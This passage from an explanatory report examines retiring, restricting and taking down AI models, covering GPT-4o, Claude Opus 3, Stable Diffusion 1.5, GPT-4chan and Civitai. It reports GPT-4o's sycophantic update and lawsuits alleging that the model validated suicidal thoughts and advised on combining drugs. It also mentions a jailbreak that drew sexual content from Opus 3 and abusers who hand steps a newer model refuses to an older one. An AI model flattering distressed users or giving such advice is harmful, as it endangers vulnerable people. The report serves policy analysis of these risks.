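That is 63 percent higher than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the problem as a choice between baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline compares a model with the technology of a fixed earlier date, such as 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises as riskier models are released. The paper found that developers' safety policies did not use or specify the two consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial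 Intelligence* (2025) particularly criticizes justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's own previous one. It calls this "a slippery slope" because developers cannot take back a release that turns out to be a mistake.

The same problem arises with old versions. Suppose two companies each sell one, worth 25 and 24 points to an abuser whose best alternative is an open-weight model worth 15. He loses one point if only the first company retires its version, and nothing if only the second does. Both companies can truthfully report that their version adds almost no risk, yet he would lose ten points if they retired both. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, but some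 courts would still hold all five operators liable.

The objection is right about total risk, but marginal risk can still be the right measure for a single decision. To predict the effect of retiring one version next month, a company has to consider what abusers will use instead, which it can't learn from a comparison with the world of 2023. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. They also point out that absolute risk is harder to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

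A developer can keep a second set of figures. If web search alone is worth 2 points to the abuser, the old hosted version in the first example adds 23 points compared with a pre-AI world and 10 compared with the present one. Publishing both figures would make it much harder for a steady rise to go unnoticed. Someone also has to decide how much total risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts that decision before the assessment, so that the limit doesn't rise with the results. When the total passes the limit, operators of similar old versions have to look at them as a group, because retiring them achieves something only if it happens at about the same time.

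## What happens when a hosted version is restricted or retired

An operator that finds an old version too easy to misuse can take several measures short of shutting it down. Stricter measures stop more misuse but also annoy more of the honest customers. OpenAI has tried most of these measures on GPT-4o, which some users loved and several families blame for a death.

### From new filters to retirement

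The mildest option is to add new filters or standing instructions and leave the old weights unchanged. An operator can do this within hours, and customers don't have to change any code. It works best against already reported jailbreaks and requests that look dangerous on their own, such as a question about making a nerve agent. It works badly when harm builds up over weeks of ordinary conversation and no single message would trigger a filter.

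The operator also has to decide which subjects to filter. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they accuse the company of using its blocking technology on requests for copyrighted material but not in conversations about self-harm.

Routing is a more intrusive method, in which software examines each message and sends the sensitive ones to a newer model, while the old version answers the rest. OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would soon do this for people in acute distress, whichever model they had chosen (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It was testing the system by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applies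 to one message at a time, so the old version returns when the conversation moves on.

Routing could also stop an abuser who does most of a job with a new model and uses an older one for the few steps the new model refuses. If the router detects those steps, it sends them to the new model anyway. OpenAI designed its router mainly for emotional conversations, but The Decoder reported signs of a second route for requests that might be illegal. Neither route will catch a request that looks innocent. The router works only in ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover products that other companies build on the API.

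Routers make many mistakes because the conversations they look for are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. If a router caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others (both rates are invented), it would send the newer model:

500 × 0.9 = 450 sensitive messages and 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995 harmless ones

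About 96 percent of the rerouted messages would be harmless. Users of the real system had a similar complaint, and The Decoder cites one user's technical review that found harmless emotional messages often went to the stricter model. ChatGPT didn't announce the switch, though it would name the active model if asked. An operator can make the router less sensitive, but then it will miss more of the 500.

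An operator can also withdraw an old version from general use and give access only to people who apply. This deters casual abusers and anyone unwilling to give a name, but how well it works depends on how carefully the operator checks applicants and whether it monitors them afterwards. The operator can close general access at once, though reviewing applications takes staff time. OpenAI already vets users of some new models, and its *Changelog* describes two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders of computer systems. A looser arrangement leaves the decision to the customer. In ChatGPT workspaces for large organisations and universities, administrators can switch on older models for everyone during a limited transition period.

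A provider can close a version to new customers without vetting anyone. OpenAI announced on 6 June 2024 that it would retire GPT-4-32K a year later, and it limited the model to existing users just 11 days after the announcement, on 17 June. Closing a version this way stops newcomers who have just heard about a weakness, but it doesn't stop existing customers who were already abusing the model or people who reach it through existing customers' products.

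An operator can define "existing" customers narrowly. When OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in 2026, it first shut out organisations that had never used it, then those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A similar rule for old versions would stop people from keeping idle accounts in reserve.

Retiring a version stops all misuse of it through the operator's standard service, including undetected misuse. It does not stop people who can rent the same version from another seller or switch to a substitute. It is also usually the slowest option because customers get notice. In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Abusers can keep using the old version during the notice period unless the operator also uses one of the quicker measures.

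### GPT-4o's faulty update and first removal

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes complaints filed in November 2025, which allege that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a day before Google's new Gemini model. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default, and OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year.

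OpenAI finished rolling out another update on 25 April 2025 and had to reverse it within days. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a training signal that scored the model's answers using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

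OpenAI had missed the problem because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the model's eagerness to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the usual test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

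The restored version was not necessarily safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. His parents' complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent and validated his suicidal thoughts, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, have also sued. They say he followed GPT-4o's advice about combining drugs, including advice it gave on 31 May, a month after the rollback, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. If these allegations, which are not court findings, are correct, OpenAI removed a bad update but left serious faults in the version it restored.

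OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign to save the model, says users flooded an online question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*.

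Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that attachment and grief explain them better than any rational judgement about lost abilities. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed nearly 1,500 posts and found attachment, but also people who had built their work around GPT-4o. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 9.7 percent of about 57,000 posts under user rights and AI governance. An operator that treats all the protesters as emotionally dependent will overlook some ordinary customer complaints.

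It is unclear whether the August removal would have made users safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27 percent of the time, and an updated version in October did so 92 percent of the time. On self-harm and suicide, the rate rose from 77 to 91 percent.

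Clinicians then compared the October version with GPT-4o and found that the newer model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide, 42 percent fewer in conversations suggesting emotional reliance, and 39 percent fewer in other difficult mental-health conversations. The exact figures deserve some caution because OpenAI defined what counted as undesired and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Still, by October OpenAI had reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's users would be better off with its successor. It had much less evidence in August, when a campaign group's tests suggested that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o on these subjects.

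### Lawsuits and the second removal

GPT-4o's return was only partial because OpenAI began routing some conversations to another model the next month. People who had campaigned for GPT-4o sometimes got the other model's answers in the emotional conversations they valued most. ITHome says a new petition asked OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

The lawsuits began at about the same time. The Raines sued on 26 August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases came from several California counties and arose from GPT-4o. By June there were at least 18 cases, and Florida had become the first US state to sue the company.

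VentureBeat (2025) reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but not the argument. He saw the users' campaign against GPT-4o's removal as a symptom of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it.

On 29 January 2026, the day before the judge's order, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models had the warmth and creative support that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits or any danger from the model, so the announcement is poor evidence that it retired GPT-4o for safety reasons.

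The 0.1 percent figure is also less informative than it looks. A petition that ITHome describes argued that ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5, that they had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If 5 percent of users were able to choose it (an invented share), then the proportion of those people who did so was:

0.1 / 5 = 2 percent

In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1 percent would still be 100,000 people. Low use makes a model easier for the company to retire, but it is a poor measure of how much the model harms its remaining users, who may be the most attached to it and so the most exposed.

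The main concern with GPT-4o was harm to its own users, not misuse against other people. This strengthens the case for retiring it, because people in distress are less likely than abusers to look for a substitute.

Fortune (2025) reported a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. It alleges that he was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT after GPT-4o's launch. The two estates sued separately, and OpenAI argued that the suits improperly duplicated each other. Federal judge Richard Seeborg disagreed. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged harm to others was a different matter from whether it encouraged self-harm. However, nobody alleges that Soelberg picked GPT-4o as a tool for committing a crime.

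### Where GPT-4o remained

GPT-4o did not disappear on 13 February. ChatGPT moved old conversations to newer models, but some business customers and programmers kept access for months.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for ordinary users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom chatbots inside ChatGPT, for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
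| API, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 |
| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

In November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, a version that handled only text chat. It had not yet announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes the extension for custom chatbots. OpenAI's help pages were unclear about what remained available. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lists GPT-4o as an available older model just below a notice that it has left ChatGPT.

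The order of these dates makes some sense for a model that mainly endangered its own users. Most people in distress use chatbot apps rather than write software, so removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT protected the largest vulnerable group first. But a company could still build a companion app on the API snapshots, and its customers would not have had ChatGPT's router. Devoted users could also reach GPT-4o. ITHome found that one campaigner used it for a live video conversation in October, almost eight months after it left ChatGPT.

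If the main danger had been help with cyberattacks, these dates would have offered far less protection. Attackers with some technical skill can use an API, and they often prefer to because it lets their own software send requests automatically.

### Why Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users in the Claude app and by request on the API. The company says it plans to grant those requests liberally, so the application process probably serves more to identify users than to exclude them.

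Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons for keeping the model available. Some users value a particular model and lose something when it is retired. Researchers also lose the chance to study it, and people inside and outside the company found Opus 3 especially interesting. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at the time of release, and praises its honesty and emotional sensitivity.

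Anthropic also thinks retirement might matter to the model itself. It says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether Claude's interests count in their own right, and would rather take easy precautions than assume they don't. Before retiring Opus 3, it asked the model about its preferences in a "retirement interview". Opus 3 expressed interest in writing outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a blog and planned to publish its essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them.

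Such an interview is weak evidence about what a model wants, or whether it wants anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the context can bias the answers. Training also shapes how a model talks about itself, so Opus 3 could express a wish for a blog whether or not it could enjoy having one. The argument for taking precautions still holds as long as they require few resources and do no harm.

Keeping every model on sale would not be cheap. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. At the invented fixed cost of $10,000 a day used earlier, ten retired models would cost:

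10 × $10,000 × 365 = $36.5 million a year

That is why the company has not promised similar access to its other models. In the longer term, it aims to find an affordable way to preserve all of its models.

Continued access to Opus 3 poses some safety risk, since it was one of the models that wrote sexual content in response to TechCrunch's jailbreak in August 2026. It probably adds little risk of serious crime, because people can now download much more capable models. The same reasoning would apply to GPT-4o, which is about the same age, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o should have stayed in ChatGPT, because a model too weak to interest a criminal can still harm a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. People also praise Opus 3 for its emotional sensitivity, so Anthropic should watch for the same kind of dependence while it keeps the model available.

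### What retirement costs

Retirement can break products whose owners don't know they depend on the old version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) describes how this could happen to a small website. Someone installs a writing assistant in 2024, and the assistant stores the name of a GPT-4o model in the site's database. A programmer who searches only the site's code will miss it. The replacement that OpenAI suggests costs less per token but reasons before answering by default, which can make it slower and break older software. Customers with fine-tuned models lose more, because OpenAI is also closing the service needed to rebuild them.

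Researchers can no longer check old results or run new tests on old models. The vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* notes that the public can no longer use the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, despite its historical importance. It also raises a concern about accountability, because a journalist or campaigner cannot demonstrate a fault in a model that nobody outside the company can run. That concern is realistic. When Sam Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI replied that his conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". The version's removal may reassure current ChatGPT users, but it makes it harder for outsiders to examine what happened in 2025.

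Developers can keep a retired model's weights privately at very little cost, since even a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping them allows for later research, bringing the model back, and making amends if models turn out to have interests. But it doesn't help websites that depend on the hosted version, and outsiders can't check that the weights still exist.

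Researcher access does more for science. In the 2024 proposals the essay discusses, Johnson and Obradovich suggested that developers could run an old model on request and charge for the cost of running and monitoring it. The fee would also deter some people from misusing the model. The essay's author objects that a company could turn away a journalist planning an exposé, and that only people with money would get access. An independent body that approved applications could address the first problem, and grants could ease the second. He doubts that a third party could afford to host old models itself, because demand would be too low.

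Repeating an experiment would sometimes require more than the model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour overnight by editing its standing instructions. A researcher studying what ChatGPT told people that month would need those instructions, the filters, and the notes ChatGPT had stored about each user. The developer would have to archive dated copies of the whole system, with strict protection for private conversations.

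Neither remedy gives devoted users what they originally wanted, which was for OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. In July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o made a more modest request, asking the company to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or at least promise not to delete them. ITHome reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. Anthropic has already promised to preserve its retired models' weights, and OpenAI could do the same at almost no cost or risk.

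Publishing the weights would be much riskier. The coalition argues that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings bear on misuse against others, but not on the harm described in the lawsuits. A downloaded GPT-4o would have no router to switch a suicidal user to a safer model, and OpenAI could never withdraw it.

### What nobody has measured

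No operator or independent researcher appears to have published a comparison of misuse before and after a hosted version was retired. The closest evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent in real ChatGPT traffic. That estimate compares answers from two versions of GPT-5 and doesn't show what people did after losing access to an old version.

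LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a death on 22 April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide with the boy in harmful ways. If that is true, retiring GPT-4o did not end such conversations, but individual lawsuits cannot show whether they became rarer.

OpenAI could investigate this with its own records. It would count harmful conversations among people who used GPT-4o, before and after its removal, and do the same for similar people who had already moved to a newer model. The second group matters because filters and habits change for everyone. With invented figures for each 100,000 conversations, suppose the count falls from 40 to 22 in the first group and from 12 to 10 in the second. The estimated effect of removal is then:

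(40 − 22) − (12 − 10) = 16 fewer harmful conversations per 100,000

GPT-4o's history is unusually useful for testing whether removing a model affects misuse. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and restored it within days, so a real effect should have appeared and then partly reversed. In 2026, some business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots for seven weeks after other users lost it, so the two groups can be compared.

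People who leave a service are the hardest to count. ITHome says that some of GPT-4o's supporters posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions when OpenAI announced the model's retirement. If a person cancels and has the same conversations with another company's chatbot, or a criminal moves to a downloaded model, OpenAI's records show an improvement that has not happened. To detect either, researchers would need to follow consenting users across services or compare records from several operators.

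## What happens when an open-weight model is taken down

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran the model. For published weights, the nearest equivalent is a takedown, in which the uploader or the hosting site removes the page where most people download the files. Existing copies still work after a takedown, which can only make new copies harder to get. How much harder depends largely on how long the files were up and whether the host also removes re-uploads.

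### What goes and what stays

Suppose that a hosting site deletes the page for the flawed March model in the first section's example.

| Way of reaching the model | After the deletion |
|---|---|
| Links to the page, and the site's own search | Lead nowhere, unless someone uploads the model again |
| Programs that install it from that address | Fail until someone changes the address |
| Companies that rent out access to it | Can carry on with their own copies |
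| Copies on people's computers | Keep working |
| Copies on other pages and sites | Stay up until those hosts act |
| File-sharing networks | Work for as long as somebody shares the file |
| Derivatives | Keep working, usually from pages of their own |

The host can also search its site for copies. The simplest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the host can find exact re-uploads even if they have been renamed. A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different hash, so the host needs other evidence to recognise it.

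A host that deletes a model for breaking its rules has the same reason to delete copies of it, but it has no such reason when the uploader withdraws the model voluntarily.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is the best-documented case. The New York company Runway ML released it in October 2022, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child-protection charity Thorn. The training images came from LAION-5B, the non-profit LAION's index of more than 5 billion web links and captions.

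In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual images of children. That December, the Observatory found real child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the training data. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared images linked in the training data with fingerprints of known abuse images. He also searched for images similar to the matches and had outside organisations check the new finds. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally confirmed. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so the model's developers had probably downloaded more such images than he could find.

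Even so, the suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries. The Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, makes only cautious claims about their effect. A model that has learned from adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so it could produce abuse images without having trained on any. The report says the illegal images probably still had some influence, and highlights repeated images of the same victims as a particular concern.

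LAION withdrew the dataset at once. Cleaning it was difficult because the sites that store such datasets keep a record of every change, and a public list of the deleted links would have directed people to the images. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleaned version helps people who train new models, but it did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had published almost two years earlier.

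The Stanford report therefore also advised developers and hosts to deprecate models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and to stop distributing them where feasible. In Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel estimated that there were thousands of these models, and at the end of December he knew of no host that had acted. He thought most of the harm came from the models, and called those based on version 1.5 "a pretty clear net negative".

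Fortune (2023) described Thiel's aim as making the old version disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet", and quoted his point that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". He was not proposing a recall, so a takedown that left copies on criminal forums could still have met that aim.

### Runway's removal and the re-uploads

Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, 253 days after the Stanford report. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The statement did not mention child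 safety. Hugging Face told Harris and his co-author David Willner that it had not taken the model down. Thorn found no sign of similar action on GitHub or Civitai, two other sites that hosted the model.

By 7 September, nine days later, a new account had put the model back on Hugging Face. The account describes its interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, and later copies of that page give these monthly download figures for its two models:

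| Date of count | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Variant for repainting part of a picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | 2.98 million | 559,000 |
| 28 April 2025 | 3.77 million | 3.31 million |
| 4 November 2025 | 2.36 million | 476,000 |

The second column gives reason to distrust both counts. Hugging Face showed almost six times as many downloads of the repainting variant in April as in January, then a fall of 86 percent by November. Such swings suggest that automatic software accounts for much of the traffic, as it does for OPT-125M. The counts also begin four months after the removal, so they can't show whether it reduced downloads. They do show that a model its publisher had withdrawn was again being downloaded in very large numbers from the same site.

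Comfy Org, which makes a popular program for running image models, posted a second copy. The file list for Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* shows that a Hugging Face employee edited the archive's description in the autumn of 2024, so at least one person at the company knew about the copy, and the company left it up. The description, reproduced in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, gives technical reasons for keeping the model, such as testing old software. It also says the main file's hash is identical to that of Runway's original, which means that anyone who downloads the file gets exactly what Runway deleted.

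Most copies attract little traffic. In April 2025, one copy on Hugging Face had 9,410 monthly downloads, while the main re-upload had about 400 times as many. A duplicate of Comfy Org's archive had three downloads in a month in the summer of 2026. A host that removed one or two popular pages would therefore interrupt most of the downloads. Users might then move to the smaller copies, but they would have to find them first.

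Versions in other formats also stayed up. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a version converted to run on Apple devices, was still on Hugging Face in September 2025. DeepInfra, which sells access to other developers' models, still had a page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that month, though the page doesn't prove the model was running.

There is no download count for the main re-upload from 2026, but people were still copying and converting the model in August of that year, almost four years after its release and two years after its removal. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* described another page that month as a mirror of Runway's deleted one. Hugging Face also hosted a new conversion for a different program. The conversion's maker had started from the main re-upload and checked that the converted weights gave matching results.

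The deletion broke some automatic installations. In June 2026, Xinference's *stable-diffusion-v1.5*, a page of instructions for a program that installs and runs models, still listed Runway's deleted address. On Hugging Face's forum, a user called aki0327 mistook the resulting error for a problem with the model's licence agreement and asked the company to reset it. Someone replied with the address of the re-upload, so the only added difficulty for this user was writing one forum post.

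### What happened to the abuse

Thorn's case study, published in November 2024, less than three months after Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, reported that models based on it were still the most popular way to make abuse images in the dark-web communities studied. This finding is poor evidence about the takedown's effect, because Thorn had already shared a draft in August and most of its observations were probably made before the takedown. Offenders also mainly used versions that hobbyists had fine-tuned on adult sexual images, and Runway's deletion did not remove those versions.

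Some figures from Thorn could serve as a starting point. In June 2023, less than 1 percent of the abuse files in its sample of these communities were photorealistic AI-generated images. A later update found the share still at about 1 percent. Among the AI-generated images alone, however, the photorealistic share had risen from 66 to 82.8 percent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had not changed, so the rise suggests that offenders were getting better derivatives of the model or becoming more skilled.

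Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Their evidence includes 2024 work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. This finding covers open image models in general and doesn't show what share of the abuse involves version 1.5. If offenders have moved to newer models, removing every remaining copy of the old one would now achieve less than it would have in 2023.

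Thorn thinks that even if the model's developers had cleaned their training data, the benefit would have been limited unless the hobbyists who fine-tuned the model were equally careful. It still recommends that hosts remove models trained on abuse images, along with their derivatives, and restore them only after someone has rebuilt them without those images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that would mean training a new model.

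### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face acted much faster against a language model in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who covers AI research, had fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from a notoriously offensive 4chan board and connected it to bots that posted there. The Gradient, a magazine about AI, reported that the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Kilcher then published the weights on Hugging Face, along with code to run the model but not the code for the bots.

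Hugging Face first removed the widget that let visitors try GPT-4chan on its page. This stopped the most casual use, but a commenter on the *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page pointed out that the greater danger was large-scale automatic posting, which required the weights, not the widget. The company then blocked all downloads indefinitely. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, it also looked for a way to give researchers access without reopening the model to everyone.

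AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* says more than 1,000 users had downloaded the model by then, while Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* puts the number above 1,400. Anyone determined to get the weights could still find a copy on the Internet Archive, where its record, Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), is dated 7 June 2022.

GPT-4chan was blocked after about a thousand known downloads, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been available for 22 months before Runway deleted it. By then people had built thousands of derivatives and many programs around Stable Diffusion 1.5, so honest users had reasons to restore it. GPT-4chan had no similar group of businesses and hobbyists who depended on it. Removing a model early probably limits the number of stored copies and leaves fewer people with a reason to make it available again.

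It is less clear how much harm the block prevented. Kilcher had started from a public model, and someone with a similar collection of posts could train another. The model was mainly good at writing abuse, which many people can do without help.

### The models that Civitai banned

Civitai is a site for sharing image models and adapters. An adapter is a small file of changes to a base model's weights, which the user applies when running the model. One adapter might imitate a style of painting, and another might reproduce a particular actress's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, were adapters designed to reproduce real people.

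Civitai's rules had allowed adapters that depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that the rules mainly covered the pictures on display, so an adapter could stay up if the images advertising it were not explicit, regardless of what people made with it. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models of real people.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the files. This notice gave people time to make copies, whereas notice that a hosted model is being retired gives customers time to test a replacement. Volunteers had begun organising an archive earlier in the month, when Civitai first signalled that its rules would change, and they uploaded many of the adapters to Hugging Face.

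404 Media could measure part of this movement because Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had kept a list of what Civitai deleted. The list contained at least 50,000 models of real people. The reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, which is roughly:

5,000 / 50,000 = 10 percent

People may have kept some of the other 90 percent privately or uploaded them elsewhere. But on this evidence, a large organised effort had restored only a minority of the deleted models to a major public site within about two months. The volunteers may well have saved the most popular models first, in which case the 10 percent they restored would account for more than 10 percent of the use.

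The archivists gave the copies uninformative names, so someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. This hid the files from moderators, but also from casual users who didn't know about the archive. A takedown still makes a model harder to find if re-uploaders have to hide it to keep it online.

Hugging Face added little to that difficulty. Its rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but not models of real people as such. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that some of the re-uploaded files were explicitly for making pornography of named celebrities. One model had been available for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list, the company removed some of the models but left others up, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded many of them.

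*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some prohibited models remained available after later removals. Its search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with sexual abuse found more than 29,000 models. Some of those terms are also ordinary words, so the total must include harmless models, but it gives an idea of how many files a moderator would have to examine.

When Civitai announced its ban, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that it would make such images harder to create, "at least temporarily". That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many people made them before and after the ban.

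### Who a takedown stops

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about cutting off supply. He argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that someone who wants a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud company's servers, and that a government can reach both. He thinks cutting off supply this way would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as other goods on the dark web. He also quotes an AI reporter, Tony Peng, who disagrees and says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that bad actors abroad "would simply download them".

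MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models, because most people would have to rent the chips to run them. Cloud companies could stop offering a ready-to-use version of the model, but they would find it harder to notice a customer who uploaded a private copy to a rented machine.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is nothing like that. Comfy Org's copy of the original file is 4.27 gigabytes, and a compressed one is half that size. Over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second, the original takes:

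4.27 × 8,000 / 100 ≈ 342 seconds

That is less than six minutes, compared with almost two days for a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights. Thiel told Hendrix that making explicit images with Stable Diffusion takes little computing power and that people can train it further at home. Once someone has the file, no cloud company can stop them from doing either.

Both sides can still be right about the same takedown, because they are thinking of different users. Suppose that 9,900 casual users each make one abusive image a month with a certain model, and 100 determined users make 1,000 each. A takedown stops 80 percent of the casual users and 5 percent of the determined ones. All of these figures are invented. The number of abusers falls from 10,000 to:

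9,900 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.95 = 2,075

That is a fall of 79 percent. The number of images falls much less, from 109,900 to:

9,900 × 0.2 × 1 + 100 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 96,980

This is a fall of only 12 percent. MacCarthy could cite the first result and Peng the second. Neither quite measures harm, because a casual user might make one picture of a classmate and cause her lasting distress, while a determined user might make a thousand pictures of the same few celebrities. If each casual user has a different victim, stopping 80 percent of them protects thousands of people.

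Many casual users never download a model. Thorn describes children using "nudifying" apps and websites to make sexual images of their classmates. The operator of such a service already has the weights, so deleting the download page makes no difference to its customers. Stopping this misuse requires shutting down the service, removing its app or cutting off its payments. Pressure from payment companies helped change Civitai's rules, and it could also work against businesses that sell access to abusive models.

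### Measuring the effect

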